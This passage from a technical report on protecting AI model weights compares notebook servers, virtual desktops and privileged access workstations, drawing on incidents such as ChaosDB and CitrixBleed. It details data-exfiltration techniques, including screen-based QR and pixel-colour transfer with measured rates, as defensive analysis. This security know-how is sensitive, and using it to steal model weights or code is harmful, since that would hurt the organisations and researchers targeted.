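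A contributor to the Jupyter forum thread *Interpreting the Security Docs* makes a case for accepting this risk. The attack requires malice, effort and a logged-in victim who opens a link, so a shared domain may be acceptable if the organisation can rely on disciplining attackers afterwards. This makes sense for a class of students but is less persuasive for a company with valuable model weights, because an attacker who controls a colleague's laptop can send links from the colleague's real account and has no reason to fear discipline.

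JupyterHub can give each user a subdomain to protect users from each other, and the project doesn't guarantee that protection without subdomains. This requires web addresses and encryption certificates that cover all the subdomains, which some institutions can't easily obtain.

Subdomains still leave one gap, called cookie tossing, in which a page on one subdomain sets a cookie that the browser then sends to another. A JupyterHub flaw disclosed in March 2024 allowed this. According to SecAlerts (2024), an attacker who lured a user to a malicious subdomain could steal files, create an access token and install an extension as a backdoor. JupyterHub 4.1 added domain-locked cookies, which one subdomain can't set for another. The project also advises running the whole service on a domain that hosts no sensitive material.

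If an organisation has to keep a shared domain, it must stop users from changing the packages or settings of their personal servers, because users could otherwise switch off the remaining protections. This restricts them only slightly, since they can still install packages for their kernels.

### Long-lived keys and the Cosmos DB flaw

In August 2021, the security firm Wiz used a hosted notebook to access the databases of several thousand Microsoft customers. Cosmos DB, a database service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, included Jupyter notebooks for exploring data. According to Wiz's *Case Study*, the researchers created a database with a notebook, ran code that gave them administrator rights on the underlying machine, and removed firewall rules stored there. They could then reach Microsoft's internal systems. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* adds that they could retrieve keys used to manage the service.

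These exposed other customers' primary keys, which give full access to a database. Wiz's *ChaosDB* warns that anyone who had stolen a key would keep that access. Since February 2021, Microsoft had turned on the notebook feature for all new accounts, so the flaw could expose customers who had never opened a notebook. The feature turned off if they didn't use it within three days, but a key stolen in that time still worked afterwards.

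Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers* quotes Microsoft telling customers that it fixed the flaw immediately after learning of it on 12 August and had no sign that anyone except the researchers had obtained keys. The company also said that accounts restricted to a private network or behind a firewall had extra protection. Fixing the flaw didn't invalidate any keys already stolen, so customers also had to replace theirs.

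An organisation that runs its own notebooks can make both mistakes on a smaller scale. If the firewall rules for a kernel are stored on the machine that runs it, an attacker who gains administrator rights can delete them. The rules belong on separate network equipment or in the cloud provider's network. The notebook should also receive credentials that expire within hours instead of a permanent storage key.

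JupyterHub had a similar problem before version 5.0, when it accepted login tokens in web addresses by default. Anyone who obtained a link containing a token could skip the login page, and an attacker could send a colleague a link that logged the colleague in to the attacker's server. Version 5.0 turned this off by default, but administrators can turn it back on.

### Research on attacks against Jupyter

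Public research covers how attackers can get into notebooks in more depth than how often they succeed. In *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, Cao (2024) classifies threats to Jupyter at research computing centres, including ransomware, data theft, account takeover and the use of GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Cao, who works at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), surveyed publicly documented threats and consulted other centres. One token-based attack was also reproduced as part of the work, according to Cao's conference slides. Cao describes the list as incomplete and preliminary. The paper contains no count of attacks, and Cao asks for a public dataset of Jupyter logs to make such studies possible.

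Jupyter's WebSocket traffic is encrypted and its format changes quickly, so it is hard to tell from network monitoring what a user ran. Jupyter's own logs mostly track usage and performance. Cao therefore proposes recording commands in the kernel itself. These records, like logs on an SSH host, should go to another machine immediately.

A companion study, *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure*, has much more data but covers attacks on supercomputers in general. Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2024) examined more than 200 successful attacks on NCSA between 2000 and 2024. They filtered out repeated scans, which reduced 25 million related alerts to 191,000, then labelled each remaining alert as part of an attack or as normal activity. In 137 incidents, about 60% of the total, the attacker downloaded source code over an unencrypted connection, compiled it into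 a module for the operating system and erased the traces.

Alerts that clearly indicated an attack, such as those for someone gaining administrator rights without permission, usually came after the damage. The team had more success looking for sequences of two to four weaker alerts. It tested one detection model on live traffic, using decoy servers, and found ransomware before staff noticed it. The results come from one centre with an open network, and the model can't stop an attack that does its damage in a single step. The results still suggest denying notebook kernels internet access, so they can't download an attacker's code directly, and denying users administrator rights, so they can't load an operating-system module.

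*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) classifies 62 security-related code changes in the programs that run notebooks. Seventeen concerned access control and 14 concerned cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends commands through a logged-in browser. Among 60 published vulnerabilities from 2015 to 2024, most of the serious ones also involved web or access-control problems. Some of the code changes weakened security to make notebooks easier for one person to set up. The resulting settings can become dangerous when an organisation reuses them on a shared server.

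Other evidence comes from notebooks that people left open to the internet. Aqua Security recorded a ransomware attack on a decoy notebook without a password, and Gould (2025) describes a cryptocurrency-mining campaign against misconfigured notebooks. Both cases are good reasons not to give notebooks a public address, but we can learn little from either about an attacker who comes through a researcher's laptop.

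### Settings and how to check them

A reviewer needs two test accounts, a laptop outside the organisation's network and permission to try attacks. These tests are necessary because the settings file shows what administrators intended, but not whether the controls work.

| Setting | Test |
|---|---|
| A subdomain for each user, with domain-locked cookies | From one test user's page, try to read the other's files. The browser should block it. |
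| Login and origin checks on every WebSocket, including terminals | Connect once without a cookie and once with a valid cookie and a false Origin header. The server should refuse both. |
| Sessions that expire within a working day | Copy a test cookie and try it the next morning, and again after logging out. |
| No public address | Scan from outside. Only the gateway should answer. |
| Tokens that expire and don't work in web addresses | List all active tokens with their owners and expiry dates, then open a link that contains one. |
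| Network rules on kernels | From a notebook cell, try to reach a website, an outside code host and the other test user's server. |
| Limited permissions for the notebook's account | From a cell, try to read a checkpoint and a gateway key. |
| Workspaces rebuilt daily | Leave marker files in the workspace, the home directory and the extensions folder, and see which survive. |
| Download limits | Download a large file, then print the same file as text in a cell. Both should count towards one limit. |

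The expiry test should cover running code as well as the login. A kernel can keep running after the researcher closes the browser, so a program that an attacker started may outlast the stolen cookie. Administrators can stop idle kernels automatically and end the rest at a fixed time. Stopping a kernel erases any results still in its memory, so researchers have to save their work and submit long computations as jobs.

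The network test should cover an attacker who has administrator rights on the notebook's machine. The reviewer deletes the local firewall rules and tries the same connections again. If any now succeeds, the organisation has the weakness that Wiz found in Cosmos DB.

Hiding the download button does little to stop a thief, who can print an encoded file in a notebook cell just as in a terminal. Encoding typically makes the file a third larger, so under a limit of 1 GB a day, 140 GB of weights would take about 187 days to steal this way instead of 140. The proxy is a good place to enforce the limit because both downloads and cell outputs pass through it. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can also record which files each user downloads, but it then carries the same risk as an SSH gateway that decrypts traffic. Files that researchers need on their laptops can go through an airlock.

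## Working through virtual desktops

With a virtual desktop, the laptop receives only a picture of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Malware on the laptop therefore lacks the download command it would have over SSH or in a hosted notebook. It can still watch the screen and type, and several researchers have shown that files can be transferred through the screen image.

### How the picture reaches the laptop

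Organisations call the servers and software behind these desktops virtual desktop infrastructure, or VDI. The login steps below follow Wei's outline of Citrix, a widely used product, in *CyberEye* (2022).

1. The researcher opens a client program or a browser, connects to the gateway and logs in.
2. The gateway checks the login against the organisation's directory of users.
3. A controller looks up which desktops this person may use, and the client lists them.
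4. The researcher picks one, and the gateway connects the client to a virtual machine in the research zone.
5. The virtual machine draws the desktop. A display protocol compresses the parts of the picture that have changed and sends them to the laptop.
6. The client paints the changes on the laptop's screen and sends back each keystroke and mouse movement.

Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) is the best-known display protocol, and VNC is a common alternative. With any such protocol, a typed letter appears only after the keystroke reaches the server and the server sends back a new picture.

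Researchers can develop on the virtual machine itself or use it to connect to another development host. Weise (2021), in *A QR-Code Optical Covert Channel in an Air-Gapped Secure Data Infrastructure*, describes a two-machine system at TU Wien, a university in Vienna. The analyst sees the desktop of the first machine and connects from there over SSH to the second, which holds the sensitive data. A cluster can work the same way, with researchers using SSH and Slurm freely inside the research zone while only the picture of the desktop leaves it.

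### Closing the other channels

Display protocols usually carry optional channels alongside the screen image. These channels make the remote machine feel local, but each one can also help an attacker.

| Channel | Normal use | What malware on the laptop can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | Copy text, and in some products files, between the two machines | Copy code out or paste a program in |
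| Drive mapping | Open the laptop's folders on the remote desktop | Save files from the research zone to the laptop |
| USB | Use a device plugged into the laptop | Attach storage and copy files to it |
| Printing | Print on a printer near the researcher | Print a document to a file on the laptop |

Administrators have to close these channels on the server or the gateway, because malware can change the settings of the client on the laptop.

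Many companies allow drive mapping in only one direction. According to Wei, they typically let the remote desktop read files from the laptop but not write to it, so an attacker can still bring in tools. Blocking reads too makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can type a program in. Weise's encoding script had 653 characters, which a practised typist could enter in about 98 seconds.

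The remote desktop also must not have general web access or email. If a researcher opens a malicious page there, the attacker gets into the research zone without touching the laptop. An attacker who already controls the laptop can use the remote browser to upload files to the internet, bypassing the limits on the display. Researchers can read email and search the web on the laptop, but if the clipboard is blocked, they have to retype any error message they want to look up.

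An organisation can give different users different channels. *Protecting sensitive research data and meeting researchers needs* (DeLong, Ingham and colleagues, 2017) describes a network at Duke University that had served more than 125 projects in three years. Ordinary users could connect only by remote desktop, with copy and paste switched off and no way to take data out. Data stewards, usually a project's data manager or lead academic, could connect through a VPN, but only from a computer that Duke's IT staff managed. This limited file transfer to a few people using better-protected machines.

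### What a compromised laptop still allows

The table assumes malware that stays on the laptop and acts as the user.

| Question | Channels open, web access on the desktop | Channels closed, no web access |
|---|---|---|
| Log in from elsewhere? | Yes, with a stolen session token, unless the gateway also checks the device or network | The same |
| Use a live session? | Yes | Yes, by reading the screen and typing |
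| Copy in bulk? | Yes, through a mapped drive or a web upload | Only through the screen |
| Keep access after a wipe? | Through a planted program that connects to an outside server | A planted program can run but can't easily report back |

The last answer in the right-hand column is an improvement over SSH and notebooks, but a planted program can still do damage by altering training code, without contacting anyone.

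For an attacker, typing as the researcher is slower than sending hidden requests to a notebook server. It is also easier to notice, because the attacker's windows and commands appear on the desktop the researcher is looking at. Malware can wait until the researcher leaves the desk, so a short idle timeout helps. An attacker with full control of the laptop's operating system can also cover the remote window with an old screenshot and work underneath.

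An infostealer that runs only once may also get pieces of past sessions. To save bandwidth, Microsoft's Remote Desktop client can store fragments of the screen in a cache on the laptop's disk. The fragments can remain after the connection ends, and public tools can reassemble them, according to VPN Central's *Windows Remote Desktop can leave behind image fragments attackers may rebuild*. A fragment might show a few lines of code or the name of an internal system. The security firm SCYTHE advises checking whether monitoring software on the laptop raises an alert when a program opens the cache folder. Administrators can also turn the cache off, or have researchers connect through a browser, which doesn't use the cache.

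With the channels closed, a virtual desktop also protects the laptop from a compromised development host about as well as a browser-based editor does.

### Moving files through the screen

In 2014 the Australian security specialist Ian Latter demonstrated Through Glass Transfer, which turns a file into a series of QR codes on one screen and reads them with a phone's camera. The first version needed a program on the machine that held the data, and defenders could look for that program. A later version avoided this by displaying the file as text, recording the video signal and reading the characters with text recognition, according to The Register's *Your data* (2014).

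Latter also built the reverse, a tool that uploads files by imitating a keyboard. Together the two tools carried a working network connection, and Hakin9's *Through Glass Transfer (TGXf)* describes an SSH session running over it. Malware on a laptop could use the same method to reach any internal service that the remote desktop can reach. Blocking SSH at the gateway therefore doesn't necessarily prevent people from running SSH through it.

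Three later experiments give a better idea of speed:

- Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, encoded data in the colours of individual pixels and flashed them across the whole screen. RDP altered the colours slightly, so the firm used only three bits per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Monie (2017), in *Exfiltration by encoding data in pixel colour values*, reports moving a 3 MB file over RDP "in a few seconds".
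- Wei turned files into a video of black and white squares, played it on a Citrix desktop about 2,000 km away and recorded the picture on a laptop. Each frame held 96 by 96 squares, the video ran at five frames a second, and every frame appeared twice in case the network lost one. A file of 1,025 KB took 372 seconds, or about 22 kbit/s.
- Weise hid QR codes inside ordinary-looking pictures, so that a person watching the session would see nothing odd. The best setting reached 3,729.53 bit/s without errors.

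Those rates give very different results for the files used earlier. The first row uses five seconds for "a few seconds", which makes the rate 4.8 Mbit/s.

| Method | 1 TB checkpoint | 140 GB of weights | 10 MB code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monie, coloured flashes | 19 days | 2.7 days | 17 seconds |
| Wei, black and white squares | 11.5 years | 1.6 years | 1 hour |
| Weise, hidden in pictures | 68 years | 9.5 years | 6 hours |

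These rates come from short tests, none of which copied a large checkpoint. A transfer that works for 3 MB may fail over several days if the session disconnects or the researcher starts using the screen. Weise's rate also excludes the time spent making the pictures. Two pictures holding 5 kB took about 86 seconds to make and 11 seconds to transfer. An attacker could make the pictures in advance, but an attacker who made and sent them in turn would average only about 400 bit/s.

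The rates could also be higher. Monie estimated that a good RDP connection might carry up to 15 bits per pixel, five times as many as the test used. An attacker can also avoid installing malware on the laptop by pointing a phone's camera at the screen. Tom's Hardware's *Streaming QR codes at 60 FPS achieves nearly 190 KB/s data rate* describes a developer who reached that speed, about 1.5 Mbit/s, between two phones. A remote desktop would probably be slower, because it may not deliver every frame intact.

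A virtual desktop therefore can't keep code or algorithmic insights from an attacker who controls the laptop. Even the slowest method moves a 10 MB repository within a working day. The attacker may not need an encoder, because text recognition can recover the code from images of the screen, with some errors. If a screen shows 60 lines of 80 characters, scrolling through 10 MB of text at one screen a second takes about 35 minutes.

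Copying 140 GB of weights would take more than a year with the two slower methods, but might take less than three days with Monie's. It isn't safe to assume that a display is too slow to leak a model without measuring and limiting the connection.

### Detecting and limiting screen transfers

Monitoring catches some of these methods more easily than others. Pen Test Partners' tool makes the whole screen flash and hides the mouse pointer, which anyone watching a recording would notice. Weise's method is much harder to spot. The Vienna system recorded the screen and sent logs to a separate machine, but the logs contained no trace of the program that made the codes, only of the image viewer opening once for each picture. An alert for a user who opens hundreds of images in a row might catch this, but it would also flag a researcher checking an image dataset.

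Changing the display settings can break a particular encoding of hidden data. In Weise's tests, two of the four VNC methods for sending the picture failed to carry the hidden data once compression was on, while the other two worked at every compression level. An attacker can respond by using larger blocks or fewer colours, which slows the transfer. An administrator can only change the settings so far without ruining the picture for the researcher.

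An egress limit on the display stream works without recognising the attacker's method. However an attacker encodes a file, the picture data carrying it has to cross the boundary, so capping the stream also caps the theft. *Remote access the APT*, InfoconDB's abstract of a talk by Latter, overstates its case in claiming that remote-access designs such as VPNs and VDI have no effect on the outcome. They may not prevent the transfer, but a gateway can limit its speed.

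Capping data is difficult because pictures use far more data than text. A cap of 1 GB a day allows an average of about 280 kbit/s over an eight-hour day. That may be enough for a terminal and an editor, but probably not for someone who scrolls quickly through detailed plots. A cap of 5 GB a day allows about 1.4 Mbit/s, and a thief would need at least 28 days to copy 140 GB of weights. Shrinking the weights to a quarter of their size first would reduce that minimum to a week.

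This gives the organisation less protection than it could get from SSH, because researchers can work over SSH with a much smaller allowance. Like other development hosts, the virtual desktop should have no access to weights, and the display limit should be a second barrier.

### Session tokens stolen from the gateway

The gateway accepts connections from researchers' laptops, often from anywhere on the internet, and holds a token for every open session. An attacker who can read its memory can use those tokens to get into the sessions without compromising a laptop.

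This happened with Citrix's NetScaler gateways in 2023. A flaw known as CitrixBleed (CVE-2023-4966) let an attacker without a password send a crafted request and get back leftover contents of the device's memory, which could include session tokens. Like the cookie stolen from CircleCI, a stolen token got the attacker past multi-factor authentication.

Citrix released a fix on 10 October 2023, but the security firm Mandiant found that attackers had been using the flaw since late August. Installing the fix didn't cancel tokens attackers had already stolen, so operators also had to end every active session, which disconnected all their users, and then look for signs of earlier intrusions. Comcast, the American cable company, later found that intruders had used the flaw between 16 and 19 October, and notified nearly 36 million customers.

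A similar flaw, CitrixBleed 2 (CVE-2025-5777), followed in June 2025. It let outsiders read parts of a gateway's memory without logging in, and Citrix again told customers to end active sessions after updating. On 10 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies one day to fix it.

An organisation that relies on a virtual desktop gateway therefore needs to be able to update it within hours and disconnect everyone at once. It can also restrict where connections come from. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, accepts connections to its gateway only from approved internet addresses, according to its *Turing security configuration*. An attacker at any other address can't send the crafted request or use a stolen token, but malware on a laptop at an approved address can still do both.

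Duke took a different approach with Proconsul, a system that shows a Windows desktop in a browser. It creates a temporary account on the virtual machine for each session, never reveals the account's credentials to the researcher, and destroys them afterwards. Because the researcher's own credentials never reach the virtual machine, an intruder who takes it over can't steal a password that opens other systems, and any credentials found there soon stop working. This limits the damage from a compromised desktop, but it doesn't protect the browser session used to reach it.

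### The Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven

The Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven is a well-documented research system built around remote desktops. It gives each project its own isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, with storage, analysis machines and internal copies of common software packages. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) sets out five tiers of sensitivity and matches the controls to each.

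| Tier | Typical data | How researchers connect | Device | Copying text out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public data, or data meant for publication | SSH or remote desktop over the internet | Any | Allowed with the project leader's permission |
| 2 | Confidential data whose disclosure would do little harm | Remote desktop from the institution's network | Any | Forbidden by a policy that users accept |
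| 3 | Personal data, sensitive commercial data | Remote desktop from a room with controlled entry | Managed | Blocked |
| 4 | Data that states or serious organised criminals may target | Remote desktop from a high-security room | Managed, and locked to a desk | Blocked |

From Tier 2 upwards the environment has no general internet access.

The tiers apply to a piece of work rather than a dataset, because combining two harmless datasets can reveal something sensitive. The data's owner, the lead researcher and, from Tier 2, an independent referee judge the tier separately and must then agree. Arenas and colleagues wanted a referee because the other two have opposite incentives. The owner doesn't lose productivity when the tier is too high, and the researcher bears less of the risk when it is too low.

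They chose remote desktops mainly to prevent what they call a "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher copies data to a laptop to make work easier. SSH makes it easy to copy files and open tunnels, so they expected people to do so even if a policy forbade it. They also argued that excessive restrictions make workarounds more likely, so they kept the lower tiers relaxed.

They acknowledged that neither a restricted SSH connection nor a remote desktop can fully prevent someone from copying data with a script that captures the screen. They thought SSH with the usual copying commands blocked could be as safe as a remote desktop if researchers used managed devices on managed networks. But they did not recommend it at Tier 2 because the available ways of blocking those commands were unreliable.

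That comparison makes sense for accidental copying. Against malware, an SSH terminal is worse than a virtual desktop unless the gateway limits its output, because it delivers exact characters at the full speed of the connection. A thief who captures images of a virtual desktop has to decode them and deal with errors.

The Alan Turing Institute has tightened its clipboard rule since 2019, when its recommendation for Tier 2 relied on users keeping a promise, although its own system already blocked the clipboard there. Current settings disable copy and paste in both directions at Tiers 2 and 3. The institute also replaced Microsoft's remote desktop service with Apache Guacamole, an open-source gateway that shows the desktop in a browser. The institute's *Deploy an SRE with Microsoft RDS* records this replacement.

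Staff check the controls by trying to break them. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist*, a tester signs in as a researcher and tries to:

- open a website from the remote desktop, download a page from the command line and look up an internet address
- paste text in each direction
- log in over SSH, both by name and by numerical address
- connect to a Tier 3 environment from home, with a managed laptop, the right VPN and valid credentials.

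All of these attempts should fail. The last one tests a rule that would frustrate many AI researchers, because they can take a managed laptop out of the building but can't open Tier 3 work on it while it is away. An attacker therefore has to act while the researcher is in the approved room, and can't act at night, on weekends or when the researcher is traveling.

The remote desktop is only part of the Data Safe Haven's defence against a compromised laptop. Tier 3 adds managed devices, on which users have no administrator rights, and a controlled room. It is meant to resist most criminals and competent individual hackers. Tier 4 covers attacks by highly capable organised crime groups and states, and the weights of a leading AI model would belong there. The Alan Turing Institute does not yet operate any Tier 4 environment, according to its *Security objectives*, so its experience can't show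 whether the design would withstand such attackers.

### Connecting a secure desktop to an AI supercomputer

Systems like the Data Safe Haven seldom have many GPUs, and most supercomputers lack their controls. A project called FRIDGE connects the two. As O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, explains, it works in three steps:

1. The supercomputer's operator isolates a group of computers from the internet and from the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to the operator of the secure environment.
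2. The secure environment's staff set up those computers as part of their own system.
3. They open an encrypted tunnel, so that the two parts can communicate with each other and with nothing else.

Researchers can then connect to the secure environment as usual and run heavy work on the supercomputer. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes a follow-on project intended to link the Turing Institute and King's College London to Isambard-AI and to Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge, for studies of heart, breast cancer and brain images.

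O'Reilly acknowledges that the supercomputer's operator agrees not to look inside the isolated part but could technically do so, which may not be enough protection for highly sensitive data. This weakness matters to any AI company that rents its GPUs. The team plans to address it with confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data hidden even from the people who run the machine, but is still evaluating whether current processors and GPUs can do this well enough.

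### Which attackers a virtual desktop stops

The best argument for virtual desktops is that the laptop only displays pictures, so an infostealer finds no source code, SSH keys or datasets on it. If the gateway also checks the device, a stolen token is of little use. DeLong and colleagues make a similar argument about computers that an organisation doesn't manage, and compare the browser to a pane of glass between the user and the protected machine. The gateway also gives defenders a single place to record sessions, limit data transfers and cut off users' access.

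The main argument against virtual desktops is that a targeted attacker who compromises the researcher's device can use the session to change training code or submit jobs as the researcher. Disabling channels such as the clipboard and file transfer doesn't remove this risk, which exists whenever a less trusted device controls a trusted system.

Most of the protection for model weights comes from where the desktop runs and how much data may leave, and an organisation can apply both controls to SSH as well. A virtual desktop adds the most protection against code being exposed on lost or infected laptops, or copied by well-meaning colleagues. Against a patient attacker who targets one researcher, it mainly makes theft slower and easier to notice.

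## Using dedicated workstations and access-controlled rooms

Gateways, hardware keys and virtual desktops still leave researchers exposed to malware on the machine they type on. A privileged access workstation (PAW) addresses this risk. The researcher uses it only for sensitive work, and the research zone accepts connections only from PAWs. Some organisations also require these connections to come from a guarded room.

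### The clean source principle

PAWs are based on the clean source principle. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* explains that, under this principle, anything that controls a system must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. For a cluster, that includes the researcher's laptop.

The rule also applies to whatever controls the laptop, including the server that installs its software and that server's administrators. If jobs on the cluster run code straight from a Git repository, anyone who can change the repository controls the jobs. An attacker needs to compromise only one of these systems or accounts.

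Microsoft makes an exception for personal devices in ordinary office work, where a breach would do less harm, but not for sensitive systems. Some vendors of privileged access management, software that controls the use of powerful accounts, argue that their products make up for a less secure device. Microsoft disagrees, citing its experience investigating incidents, though it gives no figures. It also sells tools for managing locked-down devices, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes to much the same conclusion.

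### Browsing up and browsing down

*Security architecture anti-patterns*, published by the NCSC in 2019, lists six designs to avoid. The first is "browse-up", in which someone administers a system from a device less trusted than the system. The NCSC warns that a bastion or a second login factor, often cited to justify browse-up, doesn't help if malware on the device steals the bastion credentials or hijacks the session after login. A bastion is still useful for monitoring administrators' actions, but not for confirming that the right person is issuing the commands.

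The NCSC treats any device that browses the web or reads outside email as untrusted. It recommends "browse-down", which means starting from a clean device and doing risky work in a virtual machine or on a remote computer. If a malicious email compromises the remote computer, the attacker still has to find a way back to the clean device.

By this test, a virtual desktop opened on an everyday laptop is browse-up, because the laptop relays every keystroke. Running a clean virtual machine on the laptop doesn't help. As the IT site Petri points out about administrators' machines, a virtual machine depends on the security of its host computer, so the everyday virtual machine should run on the PAW.

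The NCSC's test ranks devices but doesn't measure how much an attacker could gain. An attacker who hijacks a desktop with a capped display and no route to the weights gains far less than one who hijacks a shell on a node that reads them, yet the test classes both as browse-up. Browse-up with tight limits can be a reasonable choice for research on small models. But no limit makes the commands themselves trustworthy, which matters a great deal if they change the training code of an important model.

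### Building a workstation

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has published a specification in three parts. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Privileged Access Workstations; Part 1* (2024) covers the device, *Part 2* (2025) covers its connections, and *Part 3* (2026) covers the systems around it. ETSI aimed it first at telecoms companies but intended the principles for any industry. A build along these lines works as follows:

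1. Buy a new machine from a trusted supplier and set it up on an isolated network. ETSI rules out converting an existing device.
2. Install an operating system image and verify its checksum against the vendor's. Turn on secure boot, which starts only signed system software, and encrypt the disk with a key that the security chip protects and a PIN unlocks.
3. Give the user an ordinary account without administrator rights. The operating system runs only approved programs and logs attempts to run anything else. It also blocks USB drives by default.
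4. Leave out email, messaging and outside file storage. Block the internet except for a documented list of services, such as device management and security monitoring.
5. Issue a login that is separate from the company's normal accounts and requires a hardware security key. An attacker who steals the researcher's office password or cookie can't use it here.
6. Connect through a VPN whose private key stays in the security chip. The workstation accepts no incoming connections.
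7. Set the access gateway to refuse every other device. Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* makes the same demand of the servers themselves.

The gateway rule stops an attacker from reaching the cluster through a researcher's compromised everyday laptop. Without it, the attacker could connect from that laptop even if the researcher also had a secure workstation.

The gateway also needs a reliable list of approved devices. Microsoft's deployment instructions use a group that automatically includes every machine with a PAW tag. Anyone who can assign that tag may be able to get a machine approved, so the clean source principle applies to them too. ETSI therefore requires administrators to manage PAWs only from other PAWs.

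Connecting while travelling is harder because public Wi-Fi often requires users to log in through a web page before the VPN can start. ETSI therefore forbids such networks and suggests using a company phone as a hotspot.

A fault in the VPN or the management server could lock everyone out of the cluster, perhaps in the middle of a long training run. ETSI calls for emergency accounts that are exempt from the normal technical controls. Any use of one triggers an alert, and staff treat it as an incident of the highest severity. An attacker who obtains an emergency account's credentials can bypass the normal controls, so the organisation has to store the credentials securely and test the alerts.

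### Getting email to the user

Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* requires users of a privileged access workstation (PAW) to do email and web browsing on a separate computer with a separate account, which it describes as inconvenient. An attacker who takes over the email computer therefore has no direct connection to the PAW.

A user with only one machine can read email in a virtual machine on the PAW or on a virtual desktop that runs elsewhere. Using a virtual desktop this way is safer than using one to reach a trusted system from a risky machine. The email desktop sends the PAW a picture of its screen, so malware on it would need a flaw in the display software to reach the PAW. A remote email desktop seems preferable to a local virtual machine if the network is fast enough, because malicious attachments then open on another computer.

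The clipboard and shared folders have to stay disabled here too, or users will move files across unchecked. ETSI wants a separate transfer system that requires a login, scans incoming files, records every transfer and sends exports only to fixed destinations. Because complex formats such as Word and PDF are harder to clean, it advises converting them into simpler ones where possible. Researchers could therefore import a configuration file fairly easily, but reading papers on the email desktop would make more sense.

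### What an attacker gains from each machine

The table assumes that the gateway admits only PAWs, and that the malware stays on the machine and acts as the user.

| Question | Compromised everyday laptop | Compromised workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Log in from elsewhere? | No, the gateway refuses unlisted devices | No, if all login keys stay in hardware |
| Use a live session? | No, the laptop never has one | Yes |
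| Copy in bulk? | Only files the researcher has exported to the laptop | Yes, up to any egress limit, but the data then has to leave a machine without open internet access |
| Keep access after a wipe? | Perhaps to email and chat, but not to the research zone | Through a planted job or startup file; a planted key works only from another PAW |

A compromised privileged access workstation (PAW) is nearly as dangerous as a compromised laptop that connects over SSH with a hardware key, but attackers should find it much harder to compromise. According to ETSI, the user can't open a phishing email or visit a malicious website on a PAW, and malicious code in a software update would be unlikely to manage to contact its author. The LastPass hacker got in through media-streaming software on a home computer, and a PAW would not run such software. ETSI doesn't estimate how much rarer compromises become,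 so the case for PAWs rests on theAttack routes they close rather than on measured results.

An attacker on the everyday laptop can still do harm indirectly:

- Researchers discuss algorithmic insights in email and chat, and the attacker can read those messages.
- If researchers write code on the everyday laptop and the cluster runs it unreviewed, the attacker can change the code there. The design is then still browse-up, with the Git repository in between.
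- The attacker can write to colleagues from the researcher's real account and ask them to approve access to the weights.

Attacks can also reach the PAW from the cluster. ETSI warns that a PAW used for several systems acts as a bridge between them, even if it never connects to two at once. It suggests stronger separation between a PAW and less trusted systems, for example through a jump host. A jump host that only forwards SSH traffic wouldn't stop Calif's attack on remote editors, so a PAW needs the same precautions against untrusted hosts as a laptop does.

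### Microsoft's locked-down devices

Microsoft publishes updates on the Secure Future Initiative, its company-wide security programme. In an update that followed its September 2024 report, it said it had rolled out almost 100,000 locked-down devices, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*. In its November 2025 update, Microsoft said that all production access across its tenants, the separate cloud environments that hold its accounts and services, required a locked-down device. It was still deploying more of these devices.

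According to Microsoft's latest report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's announcement of the report, *Securing our future* (2026), reports phishing-resistant login for 99.97% of user and device pairs but doesn't update the device count.

The login figure shows little about device security, because a user can pass a phishing-resistant login on a laptop infected with malware. The device count is more useful. It suggests that locked-down machines are practical for far more people than a small team of administrators, but it doesn't show how many of those machines block email and web browsing entirely. Production engineers may also need their locked-down machines less often than AI researchers, who can spend the whole day on a cluster.

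### Administrators and researchers

Security agencies largely agree that administrators should use PAWs. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written in 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends that organisations running industrial equipment allow administration only from PAWs where possible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends dedicated, hardened workstations for administrators. The same reasoning fits a training cluster, whose administrators can grant access to the weights, raise the egress limit and perhaps delete logs. But there are few of them (Isambard-AI has only about 20), and they can do much of their work with a short list of programs.

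It is less clear whether researchers need PAWs. ETSI defines a PAW as a device for administrators, but its criteria for high-risk access also include access that can expose sensitive data. A researcher who can open a checkpoint of an unreleased model has such access, while one who only debugs a small public model does not. ETSI also advises organisations that face highly skilled attackers to use PAWs more broadly.

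The main argument for giving researchers PAWs is that these workstations reduce the chance of live-session misuse at its source, which egress limits can't do. If only administrators are well protected, an attacker can also target a researcher with access to the same weights.

But researchers constantly look things up, install packages and ask colleagues or AI tools for help. ETSI warns that people find workarounds when a design doesn't suit them. A researcher who photographs error messages or emails code to a second laptop may create a worse leak than the one the PAW prevents. Adding Python, editors and extensions to the approved list also makes the machine easier to attack. PAWs rely on the logged-in user being trustworthy, so they do little to stop a researcher who intends to steal the model.

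A remote development host weakens some of these objections. Researchers can install packages and run their code on the host, so the PAW needs little more than a display program. They still can't browse the open web from the PAW, except through a low-trust remote desktop.

Microsoft also describes a middle level, the "specialized" device. Its user has no administrator rights and can run only approved software, but can still read email and browse the web. This would stop many infostealers with little inconvenience to someone whose code runs elsewhere. But the device is untrusted by the NCSC's test because it handles outside email. It seems suitable for connecting to development hosts that hold no weights, while interactive sessions that can read valuable weights justify a full PAW. If the weights are valuable enough to attract state hackers, even a PAW may be too exposed if it is used at home.

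### Red Zones in the SL5 Standard

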